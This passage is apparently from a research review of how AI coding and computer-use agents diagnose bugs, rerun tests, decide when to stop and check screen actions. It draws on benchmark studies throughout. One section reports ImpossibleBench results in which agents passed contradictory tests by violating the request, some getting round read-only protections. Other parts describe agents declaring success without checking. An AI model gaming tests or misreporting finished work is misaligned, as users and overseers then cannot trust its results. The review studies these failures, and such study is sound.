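Diagnosis still mattered. On one benchmark, the models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and returned a wrong result. The message for an undefined name contains most of the diagnosis, while a wrong result gives little indication of where the calculation went wrong. When Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to work out the cause before repairing the code, its gain from repair rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percentage points. Some of this increase may be noise, since the share of correct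 first drafts also varied between runs.

In larger programs, evidence can help an agent without identifying the fault. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gave repair agents an account of how a failure developed during execution. About half of the sampled accounts contained no cause near the fault, yet every agent benefited. The accounts showed which code the failing test had run, where that run departed from passing ones, and which values differed. Unlike many of GPT-4's explanations, this information was true even when it was incomplete, so it narrowed the agent's search without misdirecting it.

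### Repairs that break something else

Models can make a test pass by rewriting much of the program without finding the fault. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gave models up to three attempts, with test results and error messages after each. The models passed more tests, but their edits did not become more precise. They mostly succeeded by changing more code, which can break parts of the program that already worked.

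Even a small edit can break existing tests. In one task from *FC-SWE* (2026), a file-processing routine in the web framework Django crashed when its maximum number of passes was zero. Two models wrote nearly identical fixes that differed in the position of a line, and both passed the test for the crash. One caused no other failures, but the other broke 30 existing tests. An agent that reran only the test that had failed could not have distinguished the two fixes. After a repair, an agent needs to rerun the whole suite, or at least every test that the change could affect.

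Agents also damage their own correct repairs. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 was fixing the plotting library Matplotlib. At turn 48 it wrote an edit that exactly matched part of the developers' fix. At turn 70 it added a similar edit elsewhere with one extra reference, and the tests failed. In another run, an agent attempted the same fix again 14 steps after getting it right, but replaced a larger block of text and accidentally deleted a line the program needed.

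### Revising code that is already correct

To measure this risk, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, made a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, keep revising its program even if it was already correct. The model was given 30 short Python functions to repair and had to make three revisions per run. In one condition, it received an up-to-date execution trace before each revision, consisting of the test outcome, the number of tests passed and up to three failures.

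| | After revision 1 | After revision 2 | After revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current program correct, % | 82.0 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| Some version so far correct, % | 82.0 | 84.7 | 85.3 |

By the end, 16% of runs had produced a correct program and then lost it, compared with 8% when the model received only a pass or fail verdict. With that verdict alone, the share of correct programs stayed between 70% and 72%. The second row doesn't show these losses because it counts every run that was correct at any point, so it can never fall. Reporting only that row would make it look as if more revisions help.

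The next experiment used one wrong and one correct version of each of 27 functions. Gao and colleagues asked the models to revise each program once, varying only the evidence they provided. Each condition had 135 runs per model. The table shows how many wrong programs the models repaired and how many correct ones they broke.

| Evidence | Repaired, 7B model | Repaired, 14B model | Broken, 7B model | Broken, 14B model |
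|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date trace | 113 | 120 | 5 | 4 |
| Pass or fail only | 105 | 115 | 0 | 4 |
| None | 97 | 126 | 0 | 10 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 105 | 119 | 2 | 17 |
| Trace from the wrong version | not tested | not tested | 12 | 34 |

The 14B model broke 34 correct programs when given an out-of-date trace, compared with 4 when given an up-to-date one. One function decoded a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. The wrong version used a shift of 12, and the correct version used a shift of 4. When the 7B model was given the old failure report with the corrected code, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs.

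Some of the damage was unrelated to the content of the old trace. Irrelevant text also led the 14B model to break 17 programs, perhaps because, like the old trace, it did not show that the program already passed. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the old and up-to-date traces was statistically clear, and only for the 14B model. The larger model did not make the mistake with the cipher.

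This experiment also suggests that the fall from 82% to 67% in the compulsory revisions is not typical. Here the prompt allowed the model to return its code unchanged, and with an up-to-date trace the 7B model broke 5 of 135 correct programs. In all five cases it replied only that it was done and did not resubmit the code, so the harness counted the reply as an invalid program. A harness that kept the current version after such a reply would have avoided all five losses.

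These rates determine when another revision is worthwhile. As in the earlier model of repeated self-correction, revising does harm on average once the chance that the program is already correct exceeds $q/(q+e)$, where $q$ is the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program and $e$ is the chance that it breaks a correct one. For the 14B model with an up-to-date trace, this threshold is 120/(120 + 4), or 97%. Even if an out-of-date trace repaired wrong programs just as well, the threshold would fall to 120/(120 + 34), or 78%. A program that has just passed a decent set of tests may well have a higher chance than that of being correct, so the model should not revise it.

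An agent can easily act on outdated test results by accident, because its context still contains the output of every earlier run. Gao and colleagues propose that the harness store a fingerprint of the code with each result and reject the result once the code has changed. A simpler precaution is to rerun the check after every edit, before diagnosing anything further.

They also tested a harness that accepted a revision only if it passed a check and otherwise kept the earlier version. Starting from correct programs, the 7B model broke 13 of 135 without this protection and none with it. Starting from wrong programs, it repaired 100 without the protection and 93 with it, perhaps because the harness discarded partial repairs that the model could have built on. Overall, 228 of 270 runs ended with a correct program with the protection, compared with 222 without it. But the number of runs in which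 the harness also accepted the correct program as finished fell from 219 to 211 with the protection. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most 5 percentage points on this second measure, and their data could not rule out a larger one.

A harness could avoid this trade-off by saving the last passing version without forcing the agent to work from it. The agent could then experiment, and the harness would restore the saved version if the run ended with a worse one. This adds almost no overhead, but the saved version can still contain errors that the check missed.

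### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the model signals that it has finished. Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to their 900 recorded runs of compulsory revisions. With that signal alone, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring programs to pass the tests the model could see reduced this to 2.4%, and raised the share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program from 70.3% to 77.8%. Those tests came from the same benchmark as the hidden ones, so they were probably better than the tests an agent would write for itself.

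Agents that work on whole repositories tend to keep working long after they have solved the task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each version. In successful runs, the median share of steps that came after the first correct version was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents spent most of these steps on tests and on rereading code. They had reason to, because they could not know that the hidden tests would pass. Across the settings where the researchers tracked what happened next, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version later broke it and ended with incorrect code. That is less than the 16% in the compulsory revisions, as expected of agents that mostly check code instead of editing it.

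In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how much stopping earlier would save. They replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models and scored the intermediate versions. Most of the work used Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness. Stopping at the first passing test cut costs by 24–31% but reduced the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a replication, waiting until the tests had passed twice on the same version cut costs by 23% and reduced the share solved by 1.0 point, though the data did not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

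The effect of a stopping rule on the share of solved tasks depends on what the agent would have done next:

$$\Delta Q = -\,r\,u\,\delta.$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, and $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its code afterwards. $\delta$ is the share of these later changes that repair the code minus the share that break it. In the SWE-agent harness, the same model would have changed its code after 40% of stops, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. Later changes were about equally useful in both ($\delta$ of 0.08 and 0.07), so the two-pass rule lost 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $\delta$ was −0.18 because its later changes broke the code more often than they repaired it, and the model solved slightly more tasks when stopped early.

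Asking the agent whether to submit doesn't work well. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B after its first passing test, it agreed to submit only 6–7% of the time. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, the code already passed the hidden tests. Training the model on its own runs, cut off at the second passing test, worked better. The trained model stopped on its own, which cut the cost by 30% but lost 1.2 points on average.

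Their results also show that saving the last passing version helps only slightly. Submitting that version whenever the agent had changed it and never seen the tests pass again raised the share of solved tasks by at most 0.4 percentage points. The gain is small because agents seldom finish in that position, but saving the version is still an easy safeguard.

Deciding when to give up is harder. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, stopping at the best moment, chosen in hindsight, would have saved 75% of the cost. Nearly half of that saving would have come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting the length of a repair, since successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and unsuccessful ones 12. But a 5-step limit would have cut off up to half of the successful recoveries.

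A long repair is therefore a better reason to question the diagnosis than to end the run. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that repair attempts quickly become less effective, and proposes clearing the conversation when this happens and starting again from the original task. This frees the agent from a wrong diagnosis but also discards what it has learned. In BOBA-Bench, agents seemed to repair fewer mistakes in a new conversation than in the one where they had written the code. Starting again with a short record of the failed diagnoses and the evidence against them might keep some of the benefits of both restarting and continuing, though none of these studies tested that.

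The evidence favours stopping a run that seems to be succeeding when the full set of tests passes on the exact version the agent will submit, with one repeat if the agent tends to make useful late changes. After that, only new evidence should reopen the work, such as a requirement the agent has not yet tested. No stopping rule can make up for weak tests. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the hidden tests failed about 30% of the time after the agent had seen its own tests pass.

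## Checks that approve wrong work

False passes have four main causes, which the shop's pricing function illustrates. The tests may omit a case, such as a product priced at exactly 5,000 cents. The code and the test may contain the same misunderstanding, as when the agent counts order lines instead of items in both. The tool may return the wrong value, such as an exit code of zero from `tail` instead of the exit code from the tests. The agent may also write code that passes the tests without doing the task, for example by returning the expected totals only for the tested baskets.

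### Tests that cover too little

Most of the evidence on thin coverage comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent submits a patch (a set of code changes), and hidden tests grade it. The tests come from the developers' own fix. At least one fails before the fix and passes after it, and others usually check that existing features still work. Researchers who looked more closely at passing patches rejected many of them, even though developers who knew the right answer wrote the tests, which should make them better than the ones an agent writes for itself.

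| Audit | Passing patches | Stricter check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three systems | All of the project's tests | 7.8% fail |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Comparison with the developers' fix | 29.6% behave differently |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | Strengthened tests | 19.8% fail |
| METR | 265 from five models | Review by project maintainers | About half not acceptable, after an adjustment |

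The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the other test files too, and 68 of the 877 passing patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix gave different results, and found such a test for 260 patches. A different result is not always an error. They inspected 77 of these patches and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct, but they couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

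One wrong patch was for the mathematics library SymPy. With automatic evaluation turned off, trying to create an ordinary point caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The function that finds imaginary parts returned a misleading result in that mode, and the developers corrected how the library used the result. The agent's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library would now accept points with imaginary coordinates.

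*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write stronger tests in two stages. The first stage aimed to run more of the code affected by each fix. In the second, the model invented plausible but faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and its rank from first to fifth.

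Running more code contributed little to this result. The model's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks, and tests that ran more of the affected code raised that number only to 198. Adding the tests aimed at faulty patches raised it to 251. A test can run a line of code without checking what it does, so high coverage is weak evidence that the tests would detect a mistake.

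It is sometimes debatable whether a rejected patch is wrong. One task asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, and 25 patches that passed it would fail on a numeric one. The developers' fix converts any password to text, but an agent asked to restructure the code might reasonably not think of numeric passwords. OpenAI similarly says that in benchmarks of this kind, tests from a pull request (a proposed change to a project) can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

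Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests tied to details of the developers' fix. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely would still leave 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

METR (2026) instead asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review agents' patches alongside human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know which were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, and still found that maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches did not solve the issue or broke other code, while others were verbose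 or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour don't measure.

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no chance to respond to the review, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable patches. Human judgement also varies. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an older study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches and were unanimous on only 118.

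For agents up to the end of 2025, roughly 10 to 20% of patches that passed the benchmark's tests behaved incorrectly. Newer agents may make fewer such mistakes, but the tests they rely on while working can miss errors too, and are usually less thorough than the benchmark's.

### Tests that share the author's misunderstanding

A new issue rarely comes with a test, so agents often write their own. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how often patches that pass such tests are wrong when the same model writes both. Of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the model's own test, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's tests. For GPT-4o, the figure was 58 of 176 (33.0%).

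When a patch failed its generated test, the researchers let the model revise the code or the test until the code passed. This produced 22 more passing patches from Claude, but 14 of them were wrong, and the net gain was five solved tasks. The revised patches came from tasks where the first attempt had failed. These tasks were probably harder than average, which may explain part of the high error rate, but fitting the code to a narrow test can also cause errors.

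In one task, Django displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The model revised its patch to convert values to JSON and show a placeholder when the conversion failed. The patch passed the generated test, which checked one simple value. But the hidden test also included a value that can't be converted, which Django was supposed to display in its original form.

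Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) give a simpler example in *ExecCritic*. Suppose a function fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may improve how the function handles other lists and write a test that uses only those. The patch passes, so the agent wrongly concludes that it has fixed the bug. Asking the same agent for more tests doesn't necessarily help, because it may overlook the empty list again.

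ExecCritic, published in September 2026, gives testing and repair to separate agents:

1. The Test agent reads the issue and the unfixed code, then writes a test. It never sees an attempted repair.
2. The harness runs the test on the unfixed code and accepts it only if it fails there. The Test agent can submit up to five versions. The harness then freezes the accepted test.
3. The Repair agent writes a patch from the issue and the code.
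4. The harness runs the frozen test on the patch. If the test passes, the harness submits the patch. If it fails, the Repair agent sees the output and can revise up to five times. It can't see or change the test's code, but it can submit a failing patch if it believes the test is wrong.

If the Test agent produces no acceptable test, the harness submits the first patch.

A real Django issue required the code to raise an error if a particular argument had the wrong type. The Repair agent's first patch checked the type only when the argument was not empty, so an empty list got through. The Test agent's test for this case failed, and the Repair agent corrected the condition.

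Both agents used the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The researchers varied where the tests came from and whether they had trained the Repair agent. Here, a good test fails on the unfixed code and passes on the developers' fix.

| Source of the test | Issues with a good test, % | Solved by original Repair agent, % | Solved by trained Repair agent, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Original Qwen | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
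| Trained Qwen | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

The weak tests made the results worse than having no tests. The loss must have come from false alarms, where a correct patch failed a bad test and the Repair agent then broke it. False passes can't have caused it, because when a first patch passes, the harness submits the same patch it would have submitted without a test. Requiring the test to fail on the unfixed code screens out tests that pass on everything, but tests that fail on everything still get through. With the weak tests, revisions therefore broke more correct patches than they fixed incorrect ones, which is the condition for harmful checking.

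The Test agent first learned to imitate 5,000 recorded runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised its share of good tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Using 10,000 runs brought no further gain. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that receive higher rewards. A test received a positive reward only if it failed on the unfixed code and passed on the developers' fix, and a larger one if it also separated correct patches from incorrect ones. This raised the share to 62.2%. The agent was trained only on Python. It did about as well on Rust (67%) and C++ (58%), but much worse on C (26%) and Java (2%).

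The Repair agent trained with one of the official tests as its fixed check. Its reward was highest for a patch that was right the first time, somewhat lower for one that became right after revision, and small for one that passed only the visible check. Training therefore also improved its first patches. Of the 11.4-point gain from 61.2% to 72.6%, 7.1 points came from better first patches and 4.3 from the tests and revisions. The full system also used more computation than the baseline.

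Stronger models also benefit. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, the share of solved tasks rose from 81.5% to 85.7%, about half the gain from the benchmark's own tests. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the share rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although the official tests would have raised it to 73.4%. A fix there typically has to make three failing tests pass, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified, so a single generated test probably covers less of what the issue requires.

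In all of these scores, a patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, so some of the patches counted as correct are probably wrong, as the audits found for earlier agents.

### Why more tests may make no difference

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict ExecCritic. The researchers analysed 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. In the 3,000 runs with the usual instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. In the other 2,000, the researchers told two models to write new test files and two others not to.

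| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent switched as told, % | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after, of 500 | 95% interval for the change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 93 | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 37 | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write them | 68 | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write them | 75 | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 |

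None of the changes was statistically significant. However, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write test files.

Both results can hold because the studies changed different things. Chen and colleagues changed whether agents created new test files. An agent told not to create them could still check its work by running the project's existing tests or trying out code in short commands. Agents that did write tests based them on the same understanding of the issue as their patches. Many of the test files also checked little. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files, for example, they contained an average of about 20 statements per task that printed a value and 5 that checked a condition. Printing values can help an agent understand a program, but the agent still has to judge whether the values are right.

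ExecCritic changed the quality of the test by having a separate agent write it, and the test's verdict determined whether the harness submitted the patch or sent it back. A good test could therefore help more than a file of printed values, and a bad one could do more damage. If an instruction to write tests produces both good and bad ones, their effects may cancel out. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, though some of these reversals would happen in any second run.

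The intervals also allow for a modest benefit from writing tests. Good tests added about four points in ExecCritic, and the results for Kimi and DeepSeek are consistent with a loss of that size when the agents stop writing test files. However, the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini rule out a four-point gain from telling the agents to write more tests. The evidence therefore supports improving an agent's tests, but gives little reason to expect that asking for more of them will help.

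### Tools that return wrong values

A well-designed check still misleads if the tool reports a wrong result. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi tested this in *When Tools Lie* (2026) using 31 mathematics problems. Agents worked on them with tools such as a calculator and an equation solver, while a hidden program replaced at most one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong value. With correct results and no added check, both models solved every graded problem. The table gives their accuracy when they received a wrong value.

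| Checking policy | Claude Haiku 4.5, % correct | Claude Sonnet 5, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 72.4 | 81.5 |
| Required to recheck before submitting | 100 | 100 |
| Could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Could verify a result by a different calculation | 79.3 | 84.6 |

When asked to solve $x^2 - 11x + 24 = 0$, Haiku received only the root 8. It had to recheck, noticed that a quadratic equation normally has two roots, factored this one, and found the missing root, 3.

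The optional checks helped little, mainly because the agents seldom used them. Agents used the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the alternative calculation in 19 of 55, and nearly all the trials in which they used a check ended with a correct answer. Either check might work less well if it were compulsory, since agents may have used it mostly when the error was easy to spot.

Other studies found that models gain little from reviewing a finished answer without new information. The agents in this experiment could get new information, and in 50 of the 55 trials with a required recheck they made another tool call. In 11 of those trials they only repeated the same call, which returned the right value because the fault was temporary. A tool with a permanent fault would have repeated the error. The problems were also easy enough to solve without tools, and each percentage in the table is based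 on fewer than 30 trials, so full recovery is unlikely to be typical of harder work.

Test systems make the same kind of mistake. Wu and colleagues report that correcting the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches in the Verified set, before anyone added a test. In an early repair benchmark for the PHP language, the patched PHP interpreter helped run the tests used to judge the patch, so a faulty patch could affect its own verdict.

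One precaution is to confirm that a check can fail. ExecCritic does this by running each new test on the unfixed code. An agent that piped its test output through `tail` could introduce a deliberate error and see whether the exit code changed. This exposes a check that always passes, but not one that gives wrong results only on certain inputs.

### Satisfying the test instead of the task

An agent can also produce a false pass by trying to pass the test instead of doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the written request. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the request implies 2. Agents had instructions to follow the request and to stop and report faulty tests, so any pass meant the agent had violated the request.

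GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects when one test was altered, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%. These results show that agents from 2025 often satisfied a faulty check instead of following the request, even when instructed not to. They don't show how often agents game tests in ordinary work, where they can usually pass honestly.

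The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and the agent's options. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the larger tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human intervention lowered its rate from 54% to 9%, but this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Repeated attempts with feedback raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%.

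Hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks, because agents lost useful information. Making the tests read-only preserved that performance and stopped agents from changing them, though some found other ways to pass. ExecCritic uses similar protections, since its Repair agent sees only the test's output and can submit a patch that fails the test.

### What independence guarantees

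People often recommend an independent check, but the word can refer to several arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change the check | Weakening the check to fit the work | Fitting the work to the check |
| The agent sees neither the check nor its results until it has finished | Fitting the work to the check | The check is thin or wrong |
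| Another agent writes the check without seeing the work | Copying a mistake from the work into the check | Both agents misread the request |
| Another model or a person writes the check | Some mistakes peculiar to one model | The request is ambiguous or incomplete |

Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish procedural separation, which concerns what the agent could see, from a shared interpretation, which can persist despite that separation. ExecCritic provides the first and third arrangements. Tao and colleagues say that independence in their system means separate contexts and permissions, and that the two agents can still make the same mistake. Their experiments always keep the two agents apart and vary the source of the test, so they show the value of good tests more clearly than that of separation.

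If two agents each misread one request in ten and their misreadings are unrelated, both will misread only one request in 100. But an ambiguous phrase can mislead both in the same way even when they work separately, as the shop's discount rule might, and the test then misses the error.

An independently written test can also be wrong. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), Wu and colleagues checked generated tests against large collections of correct and incorrect patches. The best method's tests failed on the unfixed code and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of 619 tasks, but they also judged every sampled patch correctly for only 9%. This standard is strict because one misjudged patch fails the task and the labels come from the benchmarks' own tests. The result still shows that a test can distinguish the original bug from one good repair and misjudge other repairs.

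When a patch fails an independent test, at least one of them is wrong, or the tool has misreported the result. So an agent should compare both with the request before changing the patch. In ExecCritic, the agent that wrote the patch has to make this comparison without seeing the test's code, so it may struggle to recognise a bad test.

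## How computer-use agents notice and undo mistaken actions

When a patch fails a test, a coding agent learns that the patch didn't produce the result the test requires. A computer-use agent, which operates programs with a mouse and keyboard, often gets no such signal. After each click, it receives a screenshot and has to judge from it whether the click did what the agent intended. If it didn't, the agent may have to undo the damage in a program that keeps no version history.

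### What a screenshot leaves out

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications and allowed some agents to act only through the screen. One task was to add three named tracks to a project in the audio editor Audacity and save it. Once the agent has named the tracks, the window looks much the same whether or not the file on disk contains them.

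The best screen-only agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. In some failed runs, the agent took plausible steps and declared success without checking the exported file or the saved state. When the researchers spelled out which menus and dialogs to use, success on a subset of 176 tasks rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, so most of these failures didn't happen because the agent didn't know the procedure.

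A click that misses its button usually leaves the screen unchanged, but so does a correct click when the program is slow to respond or the effect isn't visible. If the click missed, an agent that assumes it worked will plan its next step from a false premise, while an agent that sees only that the button is still there may click the same wrong spot again. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,265 task runs in which timeouts from repeated ineffective actions made up 72.3% of all failures.

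### Predicting what an action will do

VeriGUI, the phone-operating agent that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, makes up for the missing verdict by stating beforehand what should happen. Each step of a task follows the same cycle:

1. The agent chooses an action and writes down the change it expects, for example that tapping an icon will open the app.
2. The harness carries out the action and returns a new screenshot.
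3. The agent compares the screenshot with its prediction and records either "success" or "no change".
4. After "no change", the agent looks for the reason, such as wrong coordinates, and tries a corrected action. After "success", it goes on to the next step.

The agent predicts an action's result before seeing it, so it has a fixed expectation to compare the screen with. But like the tests an agent writes for its own code, the prediction can't show that the agent has misread the task.

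Zhang and colleagues trained the agent partly on simulated failures. They paired an unchanged screen with a history that listed an action as just taken, and penalised a false "success" four times as heavily as a false "no change". They tested other agents on similar cases, counting how often those agents repeated the failed action and how often their next action was a correct repair.

| Agent | Repeated the failed action, % | Chose a correct repair, % |
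|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0 | 37.0 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| VeriGUI-7B, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6 | 52.5 |

GPT-5.1 repeated failed actions least often but also corrected them least often. This may be partly because it has trouble locating the right element, which it also scored low on in ordinary steps. Apparently, an agent that notices a failed click still can't recover if it can't find the right place to click next.

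Training on simulated failures mattered more than extra practice on successful steps. In the smaller 3-billion-parameter version, training only on these steps lowered the share of correct repairs from 35.0% to 29.7%. Adding simulated failures raised it to 45.5%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 51.1%.

VeriGUI's main limitation is its assumption that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. A click that opens the wrong page or deletes the wrong item changes the screen, and neither of VeriGUI's two verdicts covers that case. VeriGUI-7B solved more tasks than its base model in live Android apps (25.1% against 14.9%), where such errors occur. However, it had also received general training on phone tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

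### Actions that report their own outcome

The harness can supply some of the missing information. In November 2026 the openJiuwen team (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, described one that changes what the agent gets back from each action. A typical harness sends a click to whatever window is in front and confirms only that it sent the click. The new harness does the following:

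1. The agent aims at a full-resolution image of one window. With a reduced screenshot, it would have to convert the coordinates, which can shift every click slightly without any sign of error.
2. The harness sends the input only if it can bring that window to the front. Otherwise it sends nothing and reports a failure.
3. After a successful input, it waits 0.8 seconds and returns a success mark with a new picture of the window. The mark means only that the input arrived, and the agent still has to judge from the picture whether it had the right effect.
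4. When the result is a file, the agent can read the saved file from disk and check its fonts, cell values or layout directly.

The fourth step avoids the Audacity problem because the agent examines the saved work instead of what the program displays. The harness also tracks things that never appear on screen. It reminds the agent to save after six edits, suggests a different approach when the same action has failed the same way three times, and blocks that action after six such failures.

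With Claude Opus 5, this agent scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. The best entry on the official leaderboard scored 90.2%, and Anthropic's own agent with the same model scored 83.4%. When the original OSWorld came out in 2024, the best model completed 12.2% of its tasks and people completed 72.4%. Agents that scored 30–50% in papers from 2025 and early 2026 are therefore now far behind.

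The ten-point lead over Anthropic's agent doesn't measure the value of checking, because the harness also gives the model written knowledge about each application, inspects the machine before starting, and lets the agent use shell commands. When the openJiuwen team removed the window check, the success marks and the automatic pictures, the agent lost 2 points out of 49, and neither loss came from a missing check. The agent mostly looked at the screen more often. In the image editor GIMP, it asked for 195 extra pictures instead of 61, and the estimated cost rose by 57%. Automatic checks made verification cheaper for a model that already verifies its work, but one run of each version can't show whether they also made the model more accurate.

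In one of the two lost tasks, the agent was asked to convert uppercase text to lowercase. It converted only passages written entirely in capitals, but the grader expected every capital letter to become lowercase. Reading the saved file didn't reveal the mistake, because the file contained exactly the change the agent had intended.

### How recovery falls as an error gets older

Checking each step helps most if the agent catches the error at once. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when it doesn't. Their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, appeared in May 2026 and contains 1,216 cases built from real failures by 12 agents on OSWorld. Experts found the step that caused each failure, assigned it to one or more of 11 error types, and corrected any earlier, unrelated mistakes. The test harness then replays the run through the wrong step, adds zero,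 one, three or five further steps (the error's depth), and hands control to the agent being tested.

A language model reads the agent's first response and judges whether the agent noticed the error. The benchmark separately records whether the agent later completes the task.

| Agent | Noticed the error, % | Completed at depth 0, % | Depth 1, % | Depth 3, % | Depth 5, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
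| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0 | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

Bu and colleagues trained the model RoTS-32B on synthesised recoveries. The first column of completion rates is hard to interpret because the paper describes depth 0 both as the moment just after the wrong step and as a correct start with no error. Comparing depths 1 and 5 avoids this problem. Over those four steps, the completion rates of the agents in the table fell by a fifth to a third.

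Bu and colleagues suggest that each step moves the desktop further from the goal and that the recorded history misleads the agent. The second explanation fits the finding that earlier errors in a model's context make further errors more likely. The history in these cases also came from other agents and had been converted to a different format, so an agent might recover somewhat better from its own mistakes.

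GPT-5.1 noticed about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right place to click. At depth 1, it completed 16.5% of tasks without Jedi-7B and 44.2% with it, so inaccurate clicking accounted for much of the gap between noticing an error and repairing it. Agents can also recover from an error without mentioning it in their first response, which must be why GUI-Owl-7B completed more tasks than it noticed errors in.

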